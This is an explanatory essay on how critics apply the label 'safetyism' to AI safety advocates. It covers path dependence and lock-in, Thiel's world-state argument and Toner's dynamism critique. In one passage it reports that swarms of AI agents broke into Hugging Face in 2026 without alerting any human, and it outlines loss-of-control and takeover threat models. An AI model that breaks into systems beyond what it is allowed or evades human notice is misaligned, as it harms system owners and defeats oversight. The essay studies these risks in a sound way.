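# The charge of "safetyism" in AI policy debates and the dispute over path dependence

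## What do "safetyism" and "path dependence" mean?

Critics use "safetyism" to describe a culture or politics that treats safety as a value nobody may trade against others. A book about American universities and child-rearing popularized the word in 2018. Since 2023, other critics have applied it to people who warn that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe and who want limits on its development. A neutral name for these people is "safety advocates."

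Economists call a process path dependent if its later outcomes depend on early events and are hard to change afterwards. Safety advocates and their critics both worry about this pattern in AI, and much of their disagreement is about which early events will have this effect. Some safety advocates fear that whoever builds very advanced AI first, or builds it badly, will determine the future for everyone else, while critics fear that hasty laws will.

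In September 2026 the argument reached a general audience. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, where he had worked earlier, of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other heads of AI companies then called for a slowdown. Texas Public Radio's guide to the factions, *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), uses "Safetyists" as a neutral heading, alongside "Effective altruists" and "Populist right". The word began as a criticism of something unrelated to AI.

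### Peanuts, campuses and sacred values

Pamela Paresky coined the word "safetyism". Greg Lukianoff, a free-speech lawyer, and Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, popularized it in *The Coddling of the American Mind* (2018). The book's first chapter, *The Untruth of Fragility*, defines safetyism as a culture or belief system in which "safety has become a sacred value". People who hold this value refuse to make the trade-offs that other practical and moral concerns demand, and they put safety first "no matter how unlikely or trivial the potential danger". *The Safety Police*, a magazine article by Haidt and Lukianoff, repeats the definition word for word.

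They praise the laws on children's car seats that all fifty American states passed between 1978 and 1985, and the fall in child deaths that followed the safety reforms of those years. They object to stretching the word "safety" to cover emotional upset as well as physical injury, which they call "concept creep", a phrase borrowed from the psychologist Nick Haslam. In 2014 Oberlin College told its teachers that using the wrong pronoun for a student impairs that student's safety. At Brown University, students tried to have a speaker disinvited from a debate on sexual assault. When that failed, they set up a room with cookies, colouring books, Play-Doh and a video of puppies for anyone the debate distressed.

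Lukianoff and Haidt's definition rests on the claim that overprotection backfires, and their best evidence for this is a study of peanut allergy. Researchers recruited the parents of 640 infants at high risk of the allergy. They told half to keep peanuts away from the child and half to give the child a peanut snack at least three times a week. By the age of five, 17% of the children who avoided peanuts had the allergy, compared with 3% of those who ate them. Lukianoff and Haidt think minds work in a similar way. They call children "antifragile", statistician Nassim Taleb's word for things that need stress to grow strong. They argue that shielding children from stress makes them more fragile, which leads adults to protect them more and makes them more fragile still.

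The peanut trial is good evidence about immune systems, but extending it to students' feelings is an analogy, and direct evidence is thinner. Celniker, Ringel and colleagues (2022), in *Correlates of "Coddling"*, found that students with safetyist beliefs also reported more distorted habits of thought, such as assuming the worst, but the correlation doesn't show which causes which. Some writers on education doubt that safetyism exists. The columnist John Warner titled one piece "Safetyism Was Never Real". Others object to how people use the word. Smagorinsky (2026) complained in *The times, they sure are a-changin’* that those who bring the charge tend to find safetyism in the worries of people they disagree with and to overlook their own fragility.

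### How the word moved to AI

On 17 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the online magazine Pirate Wires published *Against Safetyism* (Hobart and Huber, 2023), an essay by Byrne Hobart, who writes a newsletter on finance and technology, and Tobias Huber, a writer and company founder. In March, thousands of people had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long written about AI risk, had argued in *Time* that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. In his introduction to the essay, the magazine's editor, Mike Solana, granted that concern about AI was generally justified, but called the safety people "a little bit out of control" and suggested that their philosophy might be more dangerous than anything they feared.

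In the opening, which RealClearBooks reprinted under the same title, Hobart and Huber attack the assumptions they see behind AI doom scenarios: that engineers can't build safety measures into these systems, that nobody can contain them, that a future AI will be subject to natural selection, and that a superintelligent one will invariably turn evil. The last item describes the worry poorly. The "paperclip maximizer", one of the thought experiments they cite, is about a machine that wrecks the world without malice because it pursues a harmless-sounding goal too well.

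Hobart and Huber went further in their 2024 book, *Boom*. In a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), they argue that the obsession with "alignment", the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions and values, could slow progress so much that it becomes an existential risk itself. They group this obsession with opposition to nuclear energy, fracking and space exploration, and call safetyism "a civilizational danger".

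The word's meaning changed as it moved from child-rearing to technology. Lukianoff and Haidt argue that too much protection harms the protected child, while Hobart and Huber argue that it harms everyone who would have gained from technology that was never developed. The danger changed as well. Nobody thinks human extinction is trivial, so only the "unlikely" in the old phrase "unlikely or trivial" can still apply, and the likelihood of a catastrophe is what people dispute. The peanut argument also applies only in part. Exposure trains an immune system because the dose is small and the child survives it. A society might learn a lot from a misbehaving chatbot or a hacked company, but not from the failure that safety advocates fear most, because it would not survive.

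The vocabulary reached the business press in November 2023, when the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and gave only a vague reason about poor communication. Attention turned to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time. Parts of the movement fund work on AI risk. Semafor's *How effective altruism led to a crisis at OpenAI* reported that people with deep ties to it held three of the six board seats, and Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* named two directors who had worked in it, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. But Emmett Shear, whom the board brought in as interim chief executive, wrote that it had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

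On the Monday after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman, a hostile article in Infonomena, *Disaster Altruism and the Weekend Revolution at OpenAI*, described a "panic-oriented" class of people whom others call safetyists, "decels" (short for decelerationists), "doomers" or effective altruists, though it conceded that these groups do not overlap completely. It also blamed safetyism for pandemic lockdowns and called climate policy its original global form. By then people were using the word for almost any large precaution they disliked. Altman returned within days, and Gizmodo wrote that the board might have set back its own cause, because the drama had further radicalised the "effective accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible.

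Since then the term has become somewhat less pejorative. Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, switches between "safetyists" and "safety advocates" in an essay urging them to strike a deal with the "tech right", the pro-technology wing of Donald Trump's coalition. He describes them as perhaps the most pro-technology of that wing's adversaries, and suspects they make a convenient target because no Republican senator belongs to their camp. *The current AI strategic landscape*, a sympathetic post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses "safetyists" without hostility.

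Writers still use "safetyism" loosely as the name of a faction. Texas Public Radio separates safetyists, who do research and campaign publicly for regulation, from effective altruists, who pay for such work. Yet it counts Yudkowsky among the effective altruists, though he has spent two decades on research and public warnings. Hostile writers who want a sharper word now tend to use "doomers". The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* applies that label to both activists in the San Francisco Bay Area and Anthropic, a company that builds AI.

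### What safety advocates fear

AI safety is the research and policy work that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and safety advocates mostly concentrate on the gravest harms. They worry about misuse, such as someone with little training getting an AI system's help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. They also worry about loss of control, in which a capable system pursues goals its makers did not intend and they can no longer correct it or switch it off. Small versions of this have already happened. In the summer of 2026, for example, swarms of OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, worked together to break into the software platform Hugging Face without alerting any human. Another fear is concentration of power, because a government or company whose machines can do the work of soldiers and officials no longer needs those people's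 consent. The most extreme concern is existential risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as a threat of human extinction or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future potential. In 2023 many leading AI researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* reprints the statement. Safety advocates do not all share the same fears. In the 17 interviews with specialists summarized in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), many saw takeover by a misaligned AI as the main threat, but the interviewer met more opposition to that view than expected.

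Few of these people call themselves safetyists, and the word is an awkward fit even for people with similar views. At The Roots of Progress, a newsletter in favour of technological progress, a writer whom a reader had placed on the "safetyist" side rejected the label and called the division a false dichotomy. The writer's example was nuclear power, where containment buildings and other safety engineering did a great deal of good. That is hard to reconcile with Hobart and Huber's use of nuclear power, but both can be right, because some precautions in an industry may be excellent while others stifle it.

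### Path dependence: keyboards and increasing returns

Questions about path dependence include how hard it is to withdraw a precaution that turns out to be a mistake, and how hard it is to catch up with an AI company that gains a lead. The economists who developed the idea began by studying typewriters.

Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) asks why English-language keyboards still begin with the letters Q, W, E, R, T and Y. By his account, Christopher Latham Sholes settled on roughly that order in the 1870s to stop the type bars of an early machine from jamming. Later machines did not jam in that way, and in the 1930s August Dvorak patented a layout that its supporters claimed was much faster, but it never caught on. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists knew the layout, and typists learned it because offices had the machines, so each purchase and each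 lesson strengthened the reason for the next. Manufacturers could have rearranged the keys cheaply enough, but retraining the typists would have been expensive.

W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) turned the story into a model. The model rests on increasing returns to adoption, meaning that a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. In an example with invented numbers, people arrive one at a time in random order and choose technology A or B. Half of them prefer A by 10 points, and half prefer B by 10 points. Each earlier user of a technology adds one point to its value for the next person.

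At first everyone follows their own taste, and the gap between A's users and B's users wanders up and down like the score in a coin-tossing game. Once A happens to be 11 users ahead, the next person who prefers B would gain 10 points from taste but lose 11 from B's smaller following, so they choose A. Everyone afterwards does the same, so A's lead keeps growing. With these numbers, one technology captures the market after 121 users on average (the square of 11), and each has an even chance at the start.

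Arthur concluded that even an observer with complete knowledge of tastes and technologies could not have predicted which technology would win. A small subsidy could have tipped the market early on, but once one technology has pulled ahead, the subsidy needed to reverse its lead grows with every new user. The winner need not be the technology that would have been better in the long run. Lock-in is the extreme form of path dependence, in which hardly anything can reverse the outcome. One of Arthur's possible examples was the light-water nuclear reactor, which gained its early lead in America because the navy had developed it for submarines.

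### The Pólya urn

A simpler model, which the mathematician George Pólya studied in the 1920s, has the same logic but almost no economics. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another ball of the same colour, and repeats this as many times as they like. What share of the balls ends up red?

In two draws, the chance of red twice is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, because after one red draw two of the three balls are red. The chance of blue twice is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. For any number of draws, every possible number of reds is equally likely. A particular sequence of *n* draws with *k* reds has probability *k*!(*n*−*k*)!/(*n*+1)!, whatever the order of the colours, and there are *n*!/(*k*!(*n*−*k*)!) such sequences. Multiplying the two gives 1/(*n*+1), which doesn't depend on *k*. After 100 draws, no reds at all is exactly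 as likely as 50 reds, and in the long run every share of reds between 0 and 100% is equally likely.

Yet in any single run, the share of red balls settles at a stable level. Drawing red makes red more likely on the next draw, which preserves an early lead, and each new ball changes the share less as the urn fills. The table shows one possible run.

| Balls in the urn | Red share now | Most the next draw can move it | Chance that red ends with the majority | Typical error in predicting the final share from the share now |
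|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 red, 1 blue | 50% | 17 points | 50% | 29 points |
| 2 red, 1 blue | 67% | 17 points | 75% | 24 points |
| 9 red, 3 blue | 75% | 6 points | 97% | 12 points |
| 75 red, 25 blue | 75% | 0.7 points | over 99.9% | 4 points |
| 750 red, 250 blue | 75% | under 0.1 points | over 99.9% | 1.4 points |

After a single red draw, red has a three-in-four chance of a permanent majority. After ten draws the outcome is nearly settled, and someone who saw the urn only at the end might well invent a reason why red was bound to win.

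Real industries break the urn's strict rules, though. No balls can be removed, no third colour can be added, and the chance of drawing a colour must exactly equal its share. Arthur showed with the mathematicians Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski that even small changes to that last rule can change the long-run result. If the leading colour's chance is greater than its share, the urn moves towards a single colour, as in Arthur's market, but if it is smaller, the colours return towards balance and the early draws stop mattering. An early lead is therefore weak evidence of the eventual outcome until someone has measured how much it raises the chance of further gains.

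### When is a locked-in outcome a mistake?

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis thought economists were too quick to conclude from "history matters" that "the market got it wrong". Their paper *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) re-examined the evidence on typing. A wartime navy study that favoured Dvorak's layout was badly documented, and Dvorak was serving in the navy as an expert on such studies. A 1956 government test found no gain that would justify retraining typists. If QWERTY is about as good as Dvorak's layout, its survival does not show that the market failed.

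In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis divided path dependence into three degrees. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice persists and does no harm. A country that drives on the left, for example, has little reason to regret it. In second-degree path dependence, the choice proves worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known at the time, and switching now would cost more than it gains. People may regret such a choice, but it was not an error. In third-degree path dependence, people could have known that a better outcome was available and secured it through some feasible arrangement at an acceptable cost, but they failed to act. Only this third degree is remediable, meaning that somebody could have avoided the inefficiency, and Liebowitz and Margolis doubted that convincing examples were common.

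David answered in later papers that path dependence describes how a process unfolds, and that a process can be path dependent without ending in inefficiency. He was right about the definition, but the definition alone is not enough to justify a policy. Liebowitz and Margolis's test can fairly be applied to both sides of the AI dispute, though it is harder to apply there than to keyboards because most of the claims concern errors that have not happened yet. Anyone who warns of lock-in has to identify the better path in advance and explain why people could not simply change course later.

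Warnings about path dependence concern three areas. The first is technology, where a company's early lead might compound, especially if its AI systems speed up the research that produces better ones. It might even become what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate the world. The second is regulation. A licensing law or a new agency accumulates staff, case law and companies that have paid to comply, all of which may help keep it in place after the reasons for it have gone. If an industry grows up without rules, people also come to defend their absence. The third is the history of the safety movement. Several founders of today's leading AI companies entered the field because they took its dangers seriously, and their early decisions may have helped to start the race that safety advocates now want to slow.

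## What do critics object to when they call AI safety advocacy safetyism?

Critics who call AI safety advocacy "safetyism" may mean that advocates ignore the downsides of caution, that their advocacy leads towards a world government, that they want power for themselves, or that they are trying to settle the future in advance when nobody can plan it. These objections often appear together in one essay or speech, but none depends on the others. A critic can think the danger is real but the proposed remedy is worse, or trust the advocates completely and still think they have the probabilities wrong.

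### What caution costs

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who co-created one of the first popular web browsers, argued in two 2023 essays that slowing AI would mean losing its benefits. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, he looked forward to a patient AI tutor for every child and an AI assistant for every scientist. He called the idea that AI might decide to kill everyone a category error, because software isn't alive and has no motives of its own. A few months later, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he wrote that slowing AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called such deaths a form of murder.

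JD Vance, the American vice-president, made a milder version of this criticism at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He accepted that some safety concerns remained, but warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

Both men are pointing at a harm that is easy to miss. The victims of a harmful drug that a regulator approved can be identified, but people who die while a good drug is held back for three years usually never find out that it could have saved them. Rough arithmetic shows how this applies to AI. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, generously, that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, so that each year of delay leads to 6 million deaths. About 8 billion people are alive now. On those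 numbers, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.075 percentage points (6 million divided by 8 billion). If it lowers the chance by less, perhaps because the chance was negligible to begin with or because a less careful developer uses the year to catch up, the delay kills more people than it saves.

Andreessen and a safety advocate could both accept this calculation and still disagree about every number in it. Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error" because AI is not alive. He thereby treats the chance of catastrophe as zero, which means no delay would be worthwhile. This is the weakest step in his argument, because a machine like the paperclip maximizer could do its damage without being alive or malicious.

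Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who removed Sam Altman, thinks the charge of ignoring costs does not fit AI safety advocates at all. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Toner (2025) describes them as early adopters who admire the Industrial Revolution and think in expected values, multiplying the worth of each outcome by its probability. They also like bets with a small chance of a huge payoff, as venture capitalists do. This is a good answer to the charge of safetyism in Lukianoff and Haidt's sense, because people who calculate expected values are constantly weighing trade-offs.

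Jason Crawford, the Roots of Progress writer who refused the "safetyist" label, shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but thinks the risks need to be addressed. His June 2023 essay *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* treats safety as one of the achievements of progress. The first cars had no seat belts or turn signals, and many early X-ray technicians lost their hands to radiation. Engineers learned reliably from such disasters, but only after people had died, so during the twentieth century societies began to test more things in advance. Crawford thinks this was rational but went too far in places, and that opponents of any new technology use safety as a weapon. In 1820s Britain, one commentator thought people would as soon ride on a rocket as on a train going eighteen or twenty miles an hour, and hoped Parliament would set the limit at eight or nine.

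Crawford's "solutionism" means admitting the risks and working out how to remove them, without either dismissing them or using them as a reason to stop. In the comments at Roots of Progress, he applied this to nuclear power, where he blamed an approval system whose officials had no incentive to balance costs against benefits. One reader replied that nobody opposes all safety, and that critics object to too much of it, too soon and of the wrong kind. The reader argued that people can't foresee which controls will work, so they should improve the controls as the technology develops, and that anyone who waits for guaranteed alignment will wait forever. The reader also pointed out that the AI systems of 2023 controlled almost nothing. That point has been outdated since AI agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, but the argument about foresight has not.

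Crawford's proposal doesn't settle how fast AI development should go. When he posted *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place, a commenter pointed out that solutionism can be optimistic or pessimistic. If mistakes are mild, developers can learn by trial and error. But if there are many hidden dangers and a single mistake could doom everyone, someone who sincerely wants to solve the problem might conclude that AI progress should halt until it is solved.

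### Peter Thiel and the one-world state

Peter Thiel co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, and funded much of Vance's Senate campaign. In September 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the figure in Christian prophecy who deceives and rules the world shortly before its end. Somebody leaked the recordings. In the first lecture, which Gizmodo quoted, Thiel described the modern Antichrist as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" and gave as examples the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose research institute Thiel had once helped fund. According to The Week's *Religion*, a digest of the *Washington Post*'s reporting, he called critics like these "legionnaires of the Antichrist", whose demands for stricter global regulation could help create a single world government.

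This sounds stranger than it is. The reporter behind Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) found a fairly libertarian warning about state power underneath the theology. Thiel had set out most of the reasoning a year earlier, in an interview recorded for the Hoover Institution in October 2024, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Since 1945 people have had good reason to fear that human inventions could destroy the world. Thiel accepts this, and accepts that AI is dangerous.
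2. The usual remedy is control over the whole world. A film of 1946 about the atom bomb offered its audience "one world or none". To stop anyone anywhere from building a forbidden AI, a government would have to monitor every keystroke.
3. People who are frightened enough will hand over powers that they would otherwise refuse. A ruler who promises "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, can ask for far more when the alternative is Armageddon than he could have asked for in 1750.
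4. A world state would be worse than an ordinary tyranny, because nothing outside could check it and nobody could leave. Thiel compares it to East Germany with no escape.
5. It would also stop growth. People would then fight over a pie that no longer gets bigger, and politics would turn nastier and more autocratic. The state might even fail at its one task, and the AI go mad anyway.
6. Everyone worries about Armageddon and hardly anyone worries about the world state, so the world state deserves more of our worry.

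Thiel concludes that people who campaign for global limits on AI are helping to build a world state, whatever they intend. In path-dependence terms, he is describing lock-in, though he doesn't claim it is inevitable. He prefers the phrase "Antichrist or Armageddon" to "one world or none" because two evils prompt people to look for a third way, while the secular phrase seems to have only one acceptable answer.

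Thiel takes the link between danger and world policing from Nick Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). In it, humanity draws inventions from an urn and, unlike in Pólya's urn, never puts any back. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are mixed, and a black ball destroys the civilization that draws it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes more to luck than to care. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and a huge industrial effort. If glass, metal and an electric current had been enough, some angry or reckless person would eventually have destroyed each large city. Bostrom hypothesizes that if invention continues, a technology this dangerous will eventually appear, and that it will almost certainly devastate civilization unless policing has improved enough to stop any individual in advance and global governance has improved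 enough to stop any state. He does not say that building these powers would be wise overall, and he discusses how a tyrant might abuse them.

Thiel's case is weakest where it moves from "global limits" to "world state". Inspectors have visited countries all over the world under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since the 1970s, and the treaty has not turned into a government. Thiel offered a kind of answer in a 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, saying that agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in effect regulate the whole world because other countries defer to them. But those countries can stop deferring. During the pandemic, Russia and China gave their citizens vaccines that the FDA never authorized.

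The cheaper it is to build a dangerous AI system, the more intrusive a limit on AI would have to be. As long as building one takes a vast data centre, inspectors would need to watch only a modest number of buildings. If one could be built for the price of a laptop, Thiel's remark about keystrokes would seem more reasonable, and safety advocates who want a permanent ban would need to answer it.

The sixth step fails because neglect of a danger can't show that it is the larger one. Neglect is only a reason to look into a danger, which is how effective altruists use it when they choose what to fund. Thiel also told Douthat that he expected AI to matter about as much as the internet did in the late 1990s. On that estimate, a catastrophe seems unlikely, but slowing AI down would also mean giving up much less. His case for accepting the risk therefore has to rest on his further claim that very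 little else in technology is advancing.

In the verse from First Thessalonians, people are saying "peace and safety" when destruction takes them by surprise. Paul is usually read as warning against false reassurance, which fits someone who plays down the dangers of AI better than someone who constantly talks about them. Other objections come from within Thiel's own tradition. He hopes a political "restrainer", or *katechon*, will hold off the world state. In *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!*, the Austrian theologian Palaver (2025) replies that this idea is rooted in archaic religion, not Christianity. Palaver adds that René Girard, the thinker who influenced Thiel most, saw great danger in any new union of church and state.

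Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, raises two practical complaints about Thiel's account of the Antichrist. The first is that Thiel's Antichrist resembles everyone who would like to regulate his investments. The second is that calling those people legionnaires of the Antichrist ends the debate, because nobody can discuss the details of a rule in good faith with a servant of evil. The first complaint doesn't refute Thiel's view, since a man can profit from a true belief. The second is fair, because a reader who accepts Thiel's label has no way left to tell a sensible testing requirement from a step towards tyranny.

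Lichtenberg is less reliable on what Thiel has put in print. He reads *The Pope and the Antichrist*, which Thiel wrote with Sam Wolfe for First Things in 2026, as a portrait of a technocrat who builds harmonized regulatory regimes. But the essay is mostly about Pope Benedict XVI. It connects "peace and safety" with theologian Hans Küng and his plan for an ethic shared by all religions, and it mentions AI once, in a list of things that frighten young people. Thiel argues against AI rules in his lectures and interviews. An earlier Fortune report (2026) described his target more exactly as AI scepticism and climate activism when people tie them to far-reaching regulation and stronger global institutions.

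The third and fourth steps hold even without the prophecy. If the stakes are unlimited, a government has no obvious point at which it should stop asking for more power, and giving it too much could be very hard to undo.

### Who would be in charge?

Some critics think safety advocates know who would gain power from their proposals. An article in The Dossier, a conservative newsletter, argues that both of the groups it calls "doomers" want to install "permanent gatekeepers". It says Bay Area activists would like to stop AI but would settle for a handful of approved developers under heavy supervision, while Anthropic believes careful people can manage the danger. The article also argues that the meaning of "safety" can be expanded, citing social-media companies' trust-and-safety teams, which it says began by addressing misinformation and ended up censoring people. It grants that most of the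 people it criticizes are sincere.

Brian Chau, who ran a group that lobbied against AI regulation, made a similar case in 2024 during the fight over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against disasters. The governor vetoed it. In *From the New World*, Chau defined AI safety as "the fusion of Effective Altruism and pre-existing political interests to control AI". His evidence is mostly about money and access. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder associated with effective altruism, had given nearly $10 million to the Center for AI Safety, and a Pirate Wires article that Chau quotes claims that the Center effectively wrote the bill. He also noticed that the bill's supporters talked less about extinction and more about bioterrorism and national security as the argument moved from Silicon Valley to politicians. Nirit Weiss-Blatt,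 a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has traced grants from a few rich donors to many different institutes and campaigns.

Some critics who do not oppose regulation share its opponents' complaint about money and their suspicion of experts. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the European nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, object that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, shortly before he became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. One libertarian reader criticized Crawford's use of "we" in "how do we develop safe AI?", on the grounds that "we" would turn out to be a few elite solutionists or, more likely, a lot of bureaucrats. Pi (2025), in *Be Aware the Perils of Solutionism in AI Safety*, wants AI governance to be more democratic and has a similar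 worry about a closed community of experts deciding for everybody else.

Chau overstates how isolated the advocates were when he writes that almost everyone relevant outside effective altruism opposed SB 1047. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both supported the bill, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them for the methods behind modern AI, opposed it. Defining AI safety by a list of allies also doesn't help anyone find out whether those allies are right.

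The charge also fits some advocates much better than others. A moratorium on advanced AI would not put any developer in charge, even a careful one. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, applies its warning to every developer, including their friends. But Toner reports that people in AI safety like to ask each other for a "theory of victory", and that the vast majority of those she has heard involve a single project building the decisive AI. It may be an international project, an American one, or simply "the good AI lab wins". These theories usually leave the question of what should happen afterward for later, and they closely match what the Dossier describes.

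### Dynamism and stasis

Toner thinks critics would do better to replace "safetyism" with a distinction from Virginia Postrel's *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998). Postrel contrasts dynamism, a world of constant creation, discovery and competition, with stasis, a regulated and engineered world whose defenders value stability and control. She used this distinction to explain why 1990s politics did not divide neatly into left and right. For instance, opponents of free trade on the right worried about sovereignty and those on the left worried about social justice, but both wanted someone in charge. Toner finds some stasist tendencies in AI safety's policies and mood, though she doesn't think it is stasist by nature.

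*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* is her plainest example, and probably her least favourite paper on existential risk. She isn't sure whether Bostrom meant it as a neutral exploration or a recommendation. Either way, she says, many people in the field have picked up its tone and assume that only top-down control can deal with a sufficiently dangerous technology. When colleagues ask what she would do about black balls instead, she gives three answers. First, if pure black balls exist, humanity is probably finished anyway. Second, people who focus on solutions to black balls tend to forget how bad those solutions would be in a world without any. Third, many dangerous inventions are dark grey, meaning the harm they do depends on how society is arranged when they arrive.

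The second answer is the strongest. Under Bostrom's own definition of existential risk, a permanent worldwide surveillance state would be an existential catastrophe even if everybody survived. So someone who builds one as insurance against a black ball accepts a chance of one existential catastrophe to reduce the chance of another, and whether that is a good bet depends on two probabilities that nobody knows.

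Toner's other examples are more ordinary. Safety advocates long assumed, mostly without argument, that the world would be better off with fewer leading AI projects, and ideally with one. They reasoned that a few projects could coordinate more easily if they came close to human-level AI before anyone had solved alignment, and that governments could oversee them more easily. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper on AI races, had concluded that reducing the number of teams helps. Some advocates also try to prevent misuse through nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous capabilities in few hands. Toner prefers to use the time before a capability spreads to prepare society for it. Her examples also include the short-lived 2023 push for licensing and the theories of victory. She thinks working backwards from a goal is a fine way to think about strategy, but that a fixed end state is a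 poor target for a whole civilization.

Postrel also lists five features of rules that suit a dynamic world, and Toner looks for AI policies that match them.

| What a dynamist rule does, according to Postrel | AI policies that Toner matches to it |
|---|---|
| Lets individuals and groups act on their own knowledge | Transparency, whistleblower protection, open models |
| Applies to simple, generic units that people can combine in many ways | None |
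| Permits credible, understandable, lasting and enforceable commitments | Transparency, whistleblower protection, outside audits |
| Protects criticism, competition and feedback | Transparency, whistleblower protection, open models |
| Sets a framework in which people can create competing, more specific rules | Outside audits |

She would still want some precautions to slow a company before it releases a frontier model openly. She also likes "differential technological development", which means deliberately building technologies that defend against other technologies, but she can't find a place for it on Postrel's list.

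Toner admits she has no full solution, and the table supports this. Transparency lets the public see what a company is doing, and audits check whether it keeps its promises, but a company can be open about its plans, keep every promise and still build something it can't control. These policies work best if the dangers are dark grey.

Toner does not, though, treat objections to a remedy as grounds for dismissing the risk. Postrel would not call a world dynamic if humans were dead or powerless, however inventive it was, so dynamists have their own reasons to worry about misaligned AI. Showing that worldwide surveillance is a terrible idea does not make AI safer, and advocates can't defend such surveillance just by repeating how dangerous AI is. Toner says lists of existential risks now more often include concentrated power, and she partly credits Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher,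 for the change. People in AI safety circles had already discussed permanent AI-assisted tyranny, but in her experience they only recently began to treat it as a reason to distrust centralized solutions.

### Critics who want more rules

A second group of critics dislikes the talk of superintelligence as much as Andreessen does but, unlike him, favors regulation. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compares SB 1047 with the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Both promise safety, but SB 1047 was about mass casualties and huge financial losses, while the Blueprint was about discrimination, bias and the careful use of data, so a model could pass either test and fail the other. At Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, Kamala Harris, then vice-president, asked whether it isn't existential for a woman when an abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs. Wang thinks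 this raises the question "safety for whom?", which people tend to skip when the answer is supposed to be all of humanity. He favors stronger employment law and outright bans on some uses of AI, such as facial recognition.

Toner defends safety advocates as people who think in expected values, but Müller and Spielkamp object to that method. Counting only people alive today, a 1% chance of human extinction is an expected loss of 80 million lives. Including a possible 100 trillion future people raises the expected loss to a trillion, more than a hundred times the world's population. No present injustice can outweigh that, and the calculation leaves out rights to privacy or fair treatment altogether. They argue that the method looks neutral but determines in advance which kind of harm will count most. They add that the 1% comes from asking experts for their opinions about something that has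 never happened, not from a measured frequency like the odds of a coin toss.

The critics' first point is a stronger objection to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions, than to AI safety. The calculation about a year's delay counted only people already alive, and it still favoured delay at quite small probabilities. The second point is harder to answer, because nobody can measure a change of 0.075 percentage points in the chance of extinction, and an advocate who quotes such figures is presenting a judgement as a measurement. Still, any AI policy, including ignoring the danger, rests on some guess about how large the danger is.

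Müller and Spielkamp also accuse the whole debate of treating superintelligence as inevitable. That describes some company heads well, but it is a poor description of people who signed a letter asking for a pause, since people don't usually campaign to stop what they believe is inevitable. AlgorithmWatch instead wants more practical work: assessments of how a system affects people's fundamental rights, and investigations such as its study of how chatbots handled regional elections in Germany, which found that safeguards often failed to recognize local candidates.

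Andreessen, Müller and Spielkamp dispute the risk, or at least how advocates estimate it, even though they want opposite laws. Vance, Thiel and Toner mainly object to the remedies, though Toner takes the risk seriously. The Dossier, Chau and Weiss-Blatt object to the advocates themselves, but even if they are right about the advocates' grants and ambitions, that doesn't change the chance of a catastrophe.

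## Does the case for AI safety assume that the first to build advanced AI wins?

A common charge against safety advocates is that their whole case depends on an assumption about who gets there first. The argument that critics attribute to them has four steps:

1. Takeoff will be fast. AI will go from roughly human level to far beyond it in days or months.
2. At that speed, even a small lead over rivals grows into a decisive strategic advantage.
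3. The first system to get that far, or whoever controls it, therefore settles the future for good.
4. Nobody will get a second chance, so governments should take extreme measures now.

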